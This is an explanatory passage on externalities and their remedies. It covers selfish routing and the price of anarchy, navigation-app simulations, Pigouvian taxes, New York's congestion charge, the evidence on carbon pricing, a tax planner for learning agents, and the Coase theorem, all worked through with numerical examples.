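These limits assume the worst-case amount of traffic as well as the worst-case network. Suppose T units of traffic use Pigou's two roads, and the narrow road takes x hours when x units are on it.

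| Traffic T | Total time at equilibrium | Lowest total time | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.143 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.75 | 1.026 |

In light traffic, selfish drivers and a coordinator both put everyone on the narrow road. In heavy traffic, both send the extra drivers along the wide one. The waste then stays at 0.25 however large T becomes, so the ratio falls only because the total grows.

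Colini-Baldeschi, Cominetti and colleagues (2017), in *When Is Selfish Routing Bad?*, proved that this pattern holds in any network with polynomial delays, where the price of anarchy tends to 1 as traffic becomes very light or very heavy. Their basic result assumes that each origin-destination pair keeps a fixed share of the traffic. Wu, Möhring and Xu (2018), in *Selfishness need not be bad*, removed this assumption for heavy traffic.

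A special case helps to explain the result. If every road's delay is axᵈ, with the same d but possibly different a, an extra driver adds (d + 1)axᵈ to the total delay, which is d + 1 times that driver's own delay. Ranking routes by one's own delay then gives the same order as ranking them by the total delay they add, so selfish routing is optimal. In heavy traffic, the highest power in a polynomial is much larger than the other terms, so roads whose delay polynomials have the same degree come close to this case. The usual reason in light traffic is simpler. If one route is fastest when the roads are empty, all drivers choose it, and this also minimises the total delay.

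For delays that aren't polynomials, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues need two conditions. The first is *regular variation*. If g(t) is the delay at traffic t, then g(tx)/g(t) must approach a finite, nonzero limit for every x as t goes to zero or infinity. Roughly, when traffic is very light or very heavy, doubling it must multiply the delay by a nearly constant factor. The second is that the network be *tight*. The test for this compares every road with a single regularly varying benchmark function. It rates each route by its slowest road, and each pair of origin and destination by its best route. On the best route of the slowest pair, the delay must grow in proportion to the benchmark.

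The conditions matter even for very small networks. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues constructed three parallel roads with delays

xᵈ[1 + ½ sin(log x)], xᵈ and xᵈ[1 + ½ cos(log x)].

For d of 2 or more, these curves are smooth, increasing and convex, but their growth rates fluctuate at every scale. As traffic grows, the price of anarchy keeps rising and falling between two values above 1, so selfish routing is wasteful at every level of traffic.

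Between the extremes, the ratio can have several peaks. In *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand*, Cominetti, Dose and Scarsini (2019) studied networks with linear delays, one origin and one destination. They proved that the ratio can reach its maximum only at a level of traffic where the set of fastest routes changes. In Pigou's network that happens at T = 1, when the wide road first becomes as fast as the narrow one, and the ratio is 4/3.

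Estimates of the ratio for real cities are mostly well below the theoretical limits. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues calculated a ratio of about 1.005 for Sioux Falls, a standard test network, at its median traffic of 360,000 trips an hour. They also cite a study of commuting students in Singapore, which gave an upper estimate of between 1.11 and 1.22. Studies of Boston, London and New York found the predicted pattern, in which the ratio is 1 in light traffic, oscillates somewhat in moderate traffic and returns towards 1 in heavy traffic. The Singapore study used data on real commutes, but the others depend on modelled delays, and nobody has measured what a coordinator could achieve in these cities. If the average trip in Sioux Falls took 20 minutes, even a loss of half a per cent would add up to about 600 hours of driving for every hour of traffic.

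Wu and colleagues conclude that selfish routing isn't the main cause of congestion when demand is high, and that no policy for guiding drivers could then cut average travel time by much. This follows if the number of car trips is fixed. A good train service can reduce that number, and the theorem doesn't limit how much travel time that could save.

### Drivers who accept a slightly slower route

All these results assume that drivers always take the fastest route. In *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, Cheng and Jiang (2026) asked what happens if drivers accept any route that takes at most 1 + ε times as long as the fastest, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. They compared the total travel time with that of an exact equilibrium rather than with the optimum.

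The main example is ten copies of Pigou's network placed end to end. At the exact equilibrium, everyone takes the narrow road at all ten stages, and the trip lasts 10 hours. If the drivers are instead split into ten equal groups, and each group takes the wide road at a different stage, each narrow road carries 90 per cent of the drivers and everyone's trip lasts 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours. A driver who took the narrow road at every stage would need 9 hours, so everyone's route is about 1 per cent slower than the fastest, but everyone saves 9 per cent compared with the equilibrium. With only one copy of the network, allowing routes 1 per cent slower than the fastest would save about 1 per cent. The long chain saves more because each driver gives up a little time at one stage and benefits from other drivers doing the same at the other nine.

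An app could use this tolerance to reduce congestion, but it could also make congestion worse. Cheng and Jiang proved that if delays are polynomials of degree d, a tolerance of ε can raise or lower the total delay by a proportion of up to about √(dε). For linear delays and a tolerance of 1 per cent, that is a change of up to roughly 10 per cent.

The layout of the network matters here, although it made no difference to the 4/3 limit. A *series-parallel* network is one that can be built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side, which rules out cross-links like the one in Braess's example. On such a network, with at most h roads on any route, the total can fall by at most about hε and rise by at most ε, so slightly careless drivers can do only slight damage. These are worst cases, and finding a helpful pattern in a real city would still require a good model of its traffic.

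### Navigation apps in three Italian cities

In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (2024), Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues simulated what happens as more drivers follow the same kind of route advice. They modelled the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome, using GPS records to estimate where people travel. They took routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom settings: fastest, shortest and eco-routing, which is also designed to save fuel.

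For each service, Cornacchia and colleagues raised the share of drivers who followed it from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, and ran every step ten times with different randomly chosen drivers. The other drivers took the simulator's fastest route with random errors added, to imitate people who know the city imperfectly. The researchers then counted the road segments that carried at least one vehicle, a measure they call route diversity, and calculated carbon dioxide emissions from each vehicle's speed and acceleration.

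At low adoption, route diversity rose by about 1 per cent at most. Route diversity began to fall somewhere between 25 and 50 per cent adoption. The table gives the results for heavy traffic.

| City | Fall in route diversity at full adoption | Share of emissions on major roads, from no adoption to full | Emissions per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 11.8–14.3% | 17.6% to 36.3% | Lowest at 70–80% adoption; part of the saving then disappears |
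| Milan | 3.8–6.9% | 9.9% to 26.4% | Down 19–22% at full adoption with Google Maps and TomTom; lowest at 60–70% adoption with Mapbox and Bing Maps |
| Rome | 9.7–14.3% | 26.0% to 33.7% | Lowest at 20–70% adoption; four of the six services end up above the level without apps, by 0.5–9.1% |

The major roads in the table make up only about 6 per cent of the network. In Florence the apps moved traffic to a main road with room for it, but in Rome they sent more cars onto roads that were already busy, which may explain why emissions rose there.

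Light traffic gave better results. Full adoption cut emissions by 2 to 5 per cent in Florence and 7 to 11 per cent in Milan. Results in Rome ranged from a cut of 3.7 per cent to an increase of 2.4 per cent.

Eco-routing adds fuel use to each driver's objective but, like the other services, it still chooses a route for one driver at a time and leaves out the delay that driver causes to others.

Cornacchia and colleagues also tried an artificial grid of streets. When all vehicles had the same origin and destination, emissions kept falling as adoption rose, even though the routes became less diverse. When they added a second stream of traffic that crossed the first, the improvement levelled off. Concentrating traffic on a few roads therefore did harm only when the streams also obstructed each other.

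The simulation doesn't give a price of anarchy, because Cornacchia and colleagues compared apps with imperfect human choices and never computed the best possible routing. The apparent benefit of an app depends partly on how large they made the drivers' errors, although the results held up when they varied the size of those errors. They also requested routes based on typical traffic rather than live conditions, so the simulated apps could not react when a recommended road filled up, and full adoption in the simulation is therefore not an equilibrium. They expect feedback between apps and drivers to concentrate traffic further, but live data could also spread it out by steering drivers away from new jams. They consider road experiments impractical on the scale needed, though researchers have run a field experiment with Google Maps.

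### What the ratio leaves out

The price of anarchy depends on the global objective the analyst chooses. If the goal is to minimise the longest trip rather than the average one, the ratio in Pigou's network is 1, because somebody takes an hour under every possible split. The same waste can also produce different ratios. If all the drivers first share a stretch of road that takes 9 hours, the average trip takes 10 hours at equilibrium and 9.75 hours at best. The ratio drops from 1.33 to 1.03, although the average loss is still a quarter of an hour per driver.

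The ratio also leaves out who gains and who loses. In Braess's network, the routing with the lowest total makes 3,500 drivers 2.5 minutes slower than before the link opened, so that 500 others can save 20 minutes. The ratio is 1.24 whether those 500 are ambulance crews or the people who live nearest. When the objective is travel time, it also leaves out losses to people who aren't driving. Cornacchia and colleagues note that as apps concentrate traffic on major roads, the neighbourhoods beside them, often on the edge of a city, get more of the noise and pollution.

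The basic model assumes that drivers know every delay exactly, that each of them is too small to affect traffic, and that they have settled into an equilibrium. The last assumption may fail on the first day after a road opens, when none of its new users may be on their best route. Roughgarden and Tardos called the first two unrealistic and tested how much their results depended on them. Their guarantee about twice the traffic has counterparts for drivers who can judge travel times only approximately and for a limited number of large users, such as freight companies, provided that each large user can divide its traffic freely among routes. If each has to send everything along a single route, the guarantee can fail completely unless the users are fairly small and delays don't rise too steeply.

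## Charging each part for the harm it does

Pigou proposed taxing activities that harm others and subsidising those that help them. A *corrective charge*, also called a Pigouvian tax, equals the marginal harm an action does to others.

If the factory pays a tax of t on each unit, its profit is 12q − q²/2 − tq. Its marginal profit is 12 − q − t, so it stops at 12 − t units. A tax of 4, the harm per unit, cuts its output from 12 units to 8, where welfare is highest. The factory then keeps 32 of its 64 in profit, the government collects 32, and the laundry still suffers damage of 32. The factory would make the same choice whether the government gave the money to the laundry or spent it on schools.

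Setting the tax is harder when marginal harm changes with output. Suppose it is q/2, which is 4 at 8 units and 6 at 12. Eight units is still the best output and 4 is still the right tax. But an inspector who measures marginal harm at today's output of 12 units will set the tax at 6, and the factory will cut back too far, to 6 units. If the inspector measures again each year and resets the tax, output goes from 6 to 9, then to 7.5 and 8.25, and eventually settles at 8. The swings would grow if marginal harm rose faster with output than marginal profit fell.

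The road toll follows in the same way. If x drivers use a road and each takes c(x) hours, their total time is x·c(x), and one more driver adds

c(x) + x·c′(x).

The driver already bears the first term, so the toll should equal the second, x·c′(x). On the narrow road in Pigou's network, c(x) = x, so a toll equivalent to half an hour keeps drivers evenly split between the two roads.

No driver is better off than before the toll. Those on the narrow road drive for half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour, while the others still take an hour. The toll revenue is worth as much as the time saved, an average of a quarter of an hour per driver, so drivers gain only if someone spends that revenue on them. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga, 2012) cites a broader result that on any network with linear delays,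 marginal-cost tolls do not reduce the total burden on drivers when both travel time and tolls are counted.

These derivations assume that someone can measure the marginal harm, that everyone who causes it pays, that those who pay respond to the charge, and that nothing else in the system is distorted.

### Prices against quantities

Instead of taxing the factory, a regulator could cap its output at 8. With full information the two policies give the same result. Martin Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked which is better when the regulator has to choose before it knows the firm's costs.

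Suppose the factory's marginal profit is either 10 − q or 14 − q, with equal probability. The regulator knows only the average, 12 − q, and chooses between a tax of 4 and a cap of 8. Under the tax, the factory makes 6 units in the bad case and 10 in the good one. Under the cap, it makes 8 in both. The table compares the average welfare loss for two kinds of harm.

| Harm from one more unit | Loss with a tax of 4 | Loss with a cap of 8 |
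|---|---|---|
| Always 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Nothing up to 6 units, then 2(q − 6) | 2.67 | 0.67 |

When each unit does the same harm, the best output is 6 in the bad case and 10 in the good one, and the tax achieves both. When harm rises steeply past a threshold, the best outputs are 7.33 and 8.67, and the cap comes closer to them than the tax does.

Weitzman's formula covers the cases in between. In the factory's terms, the expected advantage of the tax over the cap is

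σ²(b − h) / 2b²,

where σ² is the variance of marginal profit, b is how fast marginal profit falls with output and h is how fast marginal harm rises. Here σ² is 4 and b is 1. With h at 0 the tax is better by 2, and with h at 2 it is worse by 2, as in the table. Many economists have used this rule to argue for taxing carbon dioxide rather than capping it. The gas builds up over decades, so one year's emissions hardly change the harm from the next tonne.

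The rule doesn't help a regulator who is wrong about the harm itself. If each unit actually does harm of 6, the best output is 6 units, but the tax and the cap both produce 8 on average, and the error causes the same loss under both. The regulator may also overlook cheap ways for victims to protect themselves, which was Coase's objection to such taxes.

Earlier work on tolls assumed that whoever sets them knows how much traffic to expect. Christodoulou and colleagues looked for rules that work at any level of traffic. They allowed a planner to slow a road down, with speed limits or controlled entry, and included the added delay in total travel time. On parallel roads, a hard limit on entry can help, but adding delay that rises smoothly with traffic never does. In Pigou's network, letting at most half a unit of traffic onto the narrow road gives the best split regardless of how many drivers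 there are. For any two parallel roads with linear delays, a simple limit keeps total time within 1.25 times the minimum, compared with 4/3 times when drivers choose freely. The best possible rule achieves a ratio between 1.191 and 1.192.

### When only part of the system pays

A town has two identical roads, each of which takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it. Drivers split evenly and every trip takes 30 minutes, which is the best possible average. The town then leaves one road free and puts a toll equivalent to x hours on the other, matching the delay each driver there causes the others. Drivers now compare 2x hours of travel and toll on the tolled road with 1 − x hours of travel on the free one, so only a third of them use the tolled road. Their trips take 20 minutes and everyone else's take 40, so the average rises to just over 33 minutes even though the toll matches the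 harm done on its own road.

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster (1956) proved the general result in *The General Theory of Second Best*. If a system can't meet one of the conditions for an optimum, meeting all the others is usually no longer best. In the example, the free road breaks one condition, and the best toll on the other road is then zero.

When the seller is a monopoly, the right correction can be a subsidy instead of a charge. Suppose the factory is the only seller, rather than one of many as before, and that it has no production costs and can sell q units at a price of 12 − q/2 each. Its profit is 12q − q²/2, the same as before, so it still chooses 12 units. But buyers now value the last unit at 6, while its harm is only 4, so output is too low.

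| Units made | Value to buyers | Harm to the laundry | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | 32 | 48 |
| 12 | 108 | 48 | 60 |
| 16 | 128 | 64 | 64 |

The monopolist holds output down to keep its price up, and this already reduces the smoke by more than the laundry's losses justify. A tax of 4 per unit would cut output to 8 and lower welfare from 60 to 48. If the government can't break up the monopoly, its best policy is to pay the factory 4 for every unit it produces, despite the smoke.

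Taken literally, the theorem could rule out almost any charge, since every real economy has some monopoly and some untaxed harm. In practice a regulator has to look for the few distortions large enough to change the answer, as Hitch and McKean asked their analysts to do. For a road toll, the obvious candidates are the nearby roads that are free to use. *For Whom the Bridge Tolls*, a study of road pricing, explains why cities don't charge for them. An ideal toll would need each driver's route and emissions as well as live traffic data. Sensors that collect all this usually cost too much, and people often reject satellite tracking on privacy grounds. Cities therefore charge drivers to cross a line around the centre.

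### New York's congestion charge

In January 2025 New York became the first US city to introduce a congestion charge. A car pays $9 a day to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street between 5am and 9pm on weekdays or 9am and 9pm at weekends, and 75 per cent less at other times. Taxi passengers pay $0.75 a trip and ride-hailing customers $1.50. The charge is a crude measure of marginal harm, because a car that crosses 60th Street to park on the next block pays as much as one that circles Midtown all day.

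The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the public transport agency that collects the toll, counted 11 per cent fewer vehicles entering the zone in the first ten months than in earlier years, according to Spangler's *After 1 year, congestion pricing in Manhattan did not significantly improve air quality* (2026). So drivers responded, but fewer entries don't prove that traffic moved faster. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) notes that the city's indicator of yellow-taxi speeds fell, while the state's before-and-after figures rose. Neither measure shows what speeds would have been without the toll.

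To estimate that, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2026), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, used anonymised records of trips on Google Maps. Their method, a *synthetic control*, combines data from other large US cities into an artificial New York that tracks the real one before the toll. The difference between the two after the toll began is the estimated effect. This comparison helps separate the toll's effect from seasonal changes in traffic. An earlier version of the study, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (2025), reported that peak speeds in the zone rose from 8.2 to 9.7 miles an hour in the first two months, a gain of 18 per cent. Traffic in most other cities was also faster in January and February than in the months before, and the study attributed a gain of 15 per cent to the toll.

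The revised estimate, based on more data, is 11 per cent. The gain was 15 per cent in the first four months and 10 per cent after that, possibly because some drivers came back once they learned that the roads had improved. The gain was largest in the afternoon, when the streets are slowest, and lasted into the evening after the full toll ended. Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect on spending in shops and restaurants or on the number of people in the area.

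Before the launch, most economists in one survey were unsure whether traffic would get worse just outside the zone, as it does on the free road in the two-road town. Cook and colleagues found little sign that it did. For each stretch of road, they measured the share of users who had also driven into the zone before the toll. Where the share was 80 to 100 per cent, as in the Lincoln and Holland Tunnels, speeds rose by 6.4 per cent. Even where it was below 20 per cent, speeds on highways and main roads rose by 1 to 1.5 per cent.

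Drivers could use the town's free road instead of the tolled one, but many of New York's free roads lead to the tolled zone, so a driver who gives up a trip into Manhattan also reduces traffic on those roads. The earlier version of the study cites research showing that London's charge reduced traffic on free roads leading into the centre, while Milan's increased traffic on free roads that drivers could use to avoid the charge.

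A small cut in traffic also saves more time on roads where delay rises steeply as cars are added. The number of cars fell by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but the increase in speed was over 5 miles an hour greater on the bridge, because it had been close to the point where traffic breaks down.

Most of the benefit went to people who paid nothing. The team's 2025 draft slides, *The Short(ish)-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, give daily totals for private cars and value an hour of a driver's time at $40.

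| Trips | Number a day | Hours saved | Average toll | Net effect on drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying the toll | 274,000 | 12,780 | $7.90 | −$1.7 million |
| Not paying | 27.3 million | 89,930 | 0 | +$3.6 million |

Drivers who paid the congestion charge saved nearly 3 minutes per trip on average, compared with about 12 seconds on trips that weren't charged. Uncharged trips still account for 88 per cent of the hours saved, because there were a hundred times as many of them. The 2026 revision also finds that most of the gains fall on uncharged trips, though the totals vary between accounts. Jalopnik's *Manhattan's Congestion Pricing Also Slashed Drive Times In The Suburbs* gives savings of 3 minutes and 8 seconds and a total of at least 461,000 hours a week.

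If their time is valued at $40 an hour, the drivers who pay are worse off, and the average trip into the zone breaks even only for someone whose time is worth $169 an hour. The same result appears in a milder form in Pigou's network. The table doesn't count the tolls as a benefit to anyone, although they come to about $2.2 million a day and the MTA spends them on running and improving public transport.

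### Cleaner air and faster ambulances

Researchers disagree about whether the toll reduced air pollution. Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect on PM2.5, the fine particles that do most of the damage to health. A Cornell University team estimated that the daily maximum concentration of these particles in the zone was 22 per cent lower in the first six months than it would have been without the toll, according to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive.

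The NYC Health Department's *Air Quality Impacts of Congestion Relief Zone Tolling* (August 2026), which the department called the most complete evaluation so far, reports that pollution generally held steady or improved slightly, and was no worse in neighbourhoods such as the South Bronx, where residents had feared diverted traffic. Spangler notes that a paper by a Columbia University researcher and others had linked the toll to an increase in one measure of particles there.

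The city's result is easier to believe than Cornell's estimate of a 22 per cent fall. The city's researchers estimate that traffic produces about 14 per cent of PM2.5 emissions and that traffic in the zone fell by roughly 10 per cent. On those figures, average pollution would drop by 1 or 2 per cent, which is hard to detect among changes in weather and heating. Even removing every vehicle would reduce it by less than 22 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because the Cornell team measured daily peaks rather than averages, and traffic may contribute more than 14 per cent in the middle of Manhattan.

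There is better evidence that the toll sped up ambulance journeys, a benefit few people had expected. Chikish, Colman and colleagues (2026), in *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, examined about 1.6 million emergency medical incidents and measured how the difference between calls on either side of 60th Street changed when the toll began. Ambulance travel times fell by 63 to 70 seconds, or 5 to 6 per cent, and little of the gain came at the expense of nearby areas. The fire department had also told crews to take patients to the nearest hospital, which shortened journeys too. That order distorts a comparison of the whole zone with the rest of the city, but it should affect both sides of 60th Street alike.

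The result also matters for how large the toll should be. The formula x·c′(x) treats a delayed ambulance as one more vehicle losing a minute, although that minute may matter far more to the patient than to a commuter. Chikish and colleagues argue that cost-benefit studies understate the value of congestion charges when they omit such effects.

### How polluters respond to carbon prices

A charge works only if it reaches someone who can change the harmful activity and has a reason to do so. If the factory's manager earns a bonus for output regardless of profit, a tax of 4 may only reduce the owners' dividends. Carbon prices are the largest test of how polluters respond to a charge. A government can tax each tonne of carbon dioxide, or cap emissions and let firms trade permits, which also puts a price on each tonne.

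Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024) provide the most thorough synthesis of the evidence in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*. They screened 16,748 studies and found 80, covering 21 schemes, that compared actual emissions under a carbon price with an estimate of emissions without one. Emissions fell by a statistically significant 5 to 21 per cent in 17 of the schemes, and the average reduction across schemes was about 10 per cent.

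Journals tend to publish striking results more readily than null ones, which inflates such averages. When Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues kept only estimates with enough statistical power, the range narrowed to 4 to 15 per cent and the average fell to 6.8 per cent. They rated 46 per cent of the studies at medium or high risk of bias, but removing those studies barely changed the average. A later review, *Effectiveness of Carbon Pricing and Compensation Instruments* (2025), still relies on their range. It also cites a comparison of 142 countries, in which annual emissions growth was about 2 percentage points lower in those with a carbon price.

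Schemes with higher carbon prices did not reliably cut emissions more. The Chinese pilot schemes, with average prices of $3 to $8 a tonne, cut emissions by an estimated 13 per cent. The European Union's scheme, at about $20, cut them by an estimated 7 per cent, and British Columbia's tax, at $18, by an estimated 5 per cent. Some firms may have had cheaper ways to cut emissions, or may have expected prices to rise. *Under what conditions and why is carbon pricing effective?*, a further review of the same 80 studies, collected 177 hypotheses about how and when these policies work and grouped them into nine mechanisms.

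The synthesis measures the effect of introducing a price in its early years, not the effect of raising an existing one. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found only nine studies that estimated how emissions respond to the price level, too few to combine. A government therefore can't use the 4 to 15 per cent range to predict how much a price of $100 would cut emissions.

Today's carbon prices are far below estimates of the harm that emissions do. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?*, cite a database of about 11,500 estimates of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, with a median of $103 and a mean of $165. They found that 71 per cent of the world's emissions have no carbon price. Less than 10 per cent are priced above $10 a tonne, and less than half a per cent above $100. A price of $10 a tonne adds about 2 per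 cent to the cost of filling a car, which a driver would hardly notice among ordinary price changes, while $100 a tonne adds about 15 per cent.

The average carbon price is now nearly $21, and 87 policies cover just over 29 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions, according to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026). The average price for the emissions covered is therefore about a fifth of the median estimate of harm.

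A charge that is too low can still raise welfare considerably. If the factory paid a fifth of the correct tax, 0.8 per unit, it would make 11.2 units, and welfare would rise from 24 to nearly 27. That is 36 per cent of the possible gain from 20 per cent of the charge, because the first units the factory gives up earn it almost nothing. Charging only some polluters is harder to justify. A steelmaker that pays for its carbon may lose customers to one that doesn't, and some of the emissions then move to the competitor instead of stopping.

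### A tax planner for learning agents

Computer scientists have tried corrective charges on software agents, whose goals their designers can change. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Agents that each have their own reward can learn to harm one another, as firms do. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023), short for "Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax", adds another learner, a *tax planner*, that changes the other agents' rewards.

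They define the externality of agent i as

Eᵢ = Q(a*) − Q(a*₋ᵢ, aᵢ).

Q is the expected total of all the agents' present and future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The externality is the difference between the two terms. The first is Q when every agent takes the action that is best for the group, and the second is Q when agent i takes its actual action, aᵢ, while all the others still do what is best for the group.

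This definition differs from the economist's because it includes what the agent itself gains or loses. For the factory at 12 units it gives 32 − 24 = 8, although the smoke costs the laundry 48. A factory that had to pay this shortfall in welfare would choose 10 units, halfway between its own best output and the best for everyone. The shortfall can never be negative, so it can't represent the help that Hua and colleagues want to subsidise. Their equation for the new reward also adds the shortfall where a tax should subtract it, although the tax rates in their proof have the right sign.

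These problems do less damage than they might, because the algorithm never calculates Eᵢ. At each step the planner sees the full state of the game and every agent's action. It then sets a tax rate θᵢ on each agent's reward rᵢ, and a share δᵢ of the revenue for each agent to receive. Agent i learns from

rᵢ − θᵢrᵢ + δᵢ(θ₁r₁ + θ₂r₂ + …).

Training repeats three steps:

1. The agents play while the planner taxes and pays them.
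2. Each agent adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward after tax.
3. The planner adjusts its tax rates and shares to increase the total reward before tax, with a penalty if taxes and payments don't balance.

In the experiments, the planner could also save revenue in a "bank" and pay it out later. This helps when the agent that deserves a payment acts before anyone has earned anything to tax.

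Hua and colleagues prove that a planner that maximises the total reward ends up with taxes "qualitatively equivalent" to the ones their definition requires. The problem arises because agents influence one another, and the proof ignores that influence, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

The simpler experiment is Escape Room. An agent can leave through a door and earn 10, but only if enough others pull a lever, and an agent loses 1 for any other change of position. With two agents, one must lose 1 so that the other can gain 10, and selfish agents each wait for someone else to pull the lever. If the planner taxes the winner at 30 per cent and gives the proceeds to the agent at the lever, the winner keeps 7 and the other agent gains 2 overall, so both benefit. Agents trained with LOPT learned to escape in a single step and reached the highest possible total, which is 9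 with two agents and 8 in a version where two of three agents must pull the lever. Ordinary selfish learners failed completely. LIO, an earlier method in which agents learn to reward each other, came close to the best total but was less stable.

In Cleanup, a harder game, agents earn 1 for each apple they pick, but apples stop growing if waste builds up in the water supply, and removing the waste earns nothing. Hua and colleagues tested two agents on small maps and five on a larger one, where apples also grew back much more slowly. With two agents, LOPT came close to the best total. Several other methods also came close on the smallest map, but some of them did much worse on the next larger map. With five agents, LOPT did better than the three other methods tested.

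In one five-agent game, one agent cleaned full time, two only picked, and two did both. The planner taxed the full-time pickers heavily and paid the cleaner, although nobody had programmed it to favour cleaning.

All four premises hold in these games by design. The planner observes every action and reward, taxes every agent and faces no monopoly or outside economy. The agents are also certain to respond to the tax, because they learn only from their reward after tax. New York's toll collectors, by contrast, know little more than which vehicles crossed a line and when. Hua and colleagues plan to develop a decentralised version, partly to reduce the computation. That version would also have to handle agents with different owners, since an owner who disliked the tax could train an agent on its original reward.

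## Bargaining and shared rules among the parties affected

A corrective charge needs an authority that can measure the harm and collect the money. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that the parties can sometimes settle the matter themselves. He also argued that protecting B from A harms A, so economists should ask how to avoid the more serious harm rather than how to stop A from harming B.

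Coase illustrated this with an English court case of 1879. A London confectioner had used a large mortar and pestle in his kitchen for more than 60 years. A doctor whose garden backed onto the kitchen then built a consulting room against its wall, and the noise stopped him from listening to his patients' chests. The court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase pointed out that the machinery had disturbed nobody until the doctor built the room, so both men caused the nuisance, just as sparks and crops are both necessary for a crop fire.

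This claim is about costs rather than blame, so one can accept that both parties are needed for the harm to occur and still think a polluter ought to pay for it.

### The same output, whoever holds the right

If the law lets the factory emit unlimited smoke, both sides gain, as before, when the laundry pays it between 8 and 16 to cut output from 12 units to 8. If the laundry instead has a right to clean air, the factory must close unless the laundry gives it permission to operate. Making 8 units would earn the factory 64 and cost the laundry 32, so both gain if the factory pays between 32 and 64 for permission. The factory will not buy permission for a ninth unit, which would earn it 3.5 and cost the laundry 4.

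| | Factory holds the right | Laundry holds the right |
|---|---|---|
| Output without a deal | 12 | 0 |
| Output with a deal | 8 | 8 |
| Payment | Laundry pays 8 to 16 | Factory pays 32 to 64 |
| Factory's final position, if they split the gain equally | 76 | 16 |
| Laundry's final position | −44 | 16 |

Output is the same in both columns, and welfare is 32 in both. But the right is worth 60 to whichever firm holds it, so both firms will care which of them the law gives it to.

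The laundry makes a final offer. If it holds the right, the most it can charge for permission to make q units is the factory's whole profit, 12q − q²/2. After smoke damage of 4q, it keeps 12q − q²/2 − 4q, which is welfare, W(q). If the factory holds the right, the laundry has to leave it with at least the 72 it could earn by refusing, and ends up with W(q) − 72. Subtracting a constant does not change which q is best, so the laundry proposes 8 units in both cases.

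Coase's main example was a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a farmer's land, where adding a third steer to the herd destroys another $3 of crops. If the cattle-raiser is liable, the third steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to do without it, so he gives up that payment by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it brings in at least $3 more than its other costs.

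Bargaining can also change what the victim does. Suppose a strip of land yields a crop worth $12 that costs $10 to grow, and the cattle eat $3 of it. If the cattle-raiser compensates the farmer in full, the farmer still makes $2 and keeps planting, even though the remaining $9 of crop is worth less than the cost of growing it. Both would do better if the cattle-raiser paid the farmer $2.50 to leave the strip unplanted.

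The economist George Stigler later named the result the *Coase theorem*. If rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the same efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. Coase did not expect bargaining to be free, and in his 1991 Nobel lecture he urged economists to "study the world of positive transaction costs".

### Rights that both sides claim

Two parties can trade a right only if they agree who has it. Deryugina, Moore and Tol (2021), in *Environmental Applications of the Coase Theorem*, looked for real bargains over pollution and found that many disputes which seemed easy to settle went to court. In the United States, a major reason was disagreement over who held the right. The common law forbids "unreasonable interference" with a neighbour's enjoyment of his property, a phrase open to dispute, and the Supreme Court has had to rule on the meaning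 of "navigable waterway" and "flood or flood waters".

The factory and the laundry could get stuck in the same way. Suppose each believes it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and a trial costs each of them 10. If they expect to make a deal after the verdict and split the gain, the factory expects to end up with 54 and the laundry expects to end up with −6. Neither will accept less in a settlement. Those demands add up to 48, but the most they can achieve together is 32, so they go to trial and spend 20.

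When the likely verdict is clear, the threat of a lawsuit can produce a deal. Residents of Cheshire, Ohio, worried about fly ash from American Electric Power's coal-fired power station, and their lawyers threatened to sue. In 2002 the company bought all 90 houses there at well above their market value, and the residents never sued.

### Deals that cost more than they gain

*Transaction costs* are the costs of finding the other parties, bargaining with them and enforcing the deal. When the factory holds the right, a deal raises welfare from 24 to 32, so it is worth making only if transaction costs are below 8. When the laundry holds the right, a deal raises welfare from 0 to 32, so it is worth making as long as they are below 32.

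| Cost of making a deal | Welfare if the factory holds the right | Welfare if the laundry holds the right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 | 27 | 27 |
| 10 | 24 (no deal) | 22 |
| 40 | 24 (no deal) | 0 (no deal) |

Once deals become too expensive, the court's decision settles how much the factory produces. Here the factory should have the right. If each unit did harm of 10 instead of 4, the laundry should have it, because without a deal welfare would be −48 if the factory made 12 units and zero if it closed. The judges in the confectioner's case believed they were deciding how people would use the land. Coase argued that this was true only if a bargain would have cost more than the parties could gain from it.

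Laboratory experiments support the theorem when its premises hold. Deryugina and colleagues describe the best-known test, by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in 1982. The experimenters gave one participant the right to choose everyone's payoffs and let the others offer money to change that choice. When everyone knew the payoffs and one person held the right, 89.5 per cent of 114 decisions were efficient. The rate was substantially lower when information was limited and two people held the right jointly. A later meta-analysis found that transaction costs and time limits made efficient outcomes less likely, while face-to-face bargaining made them more likely.

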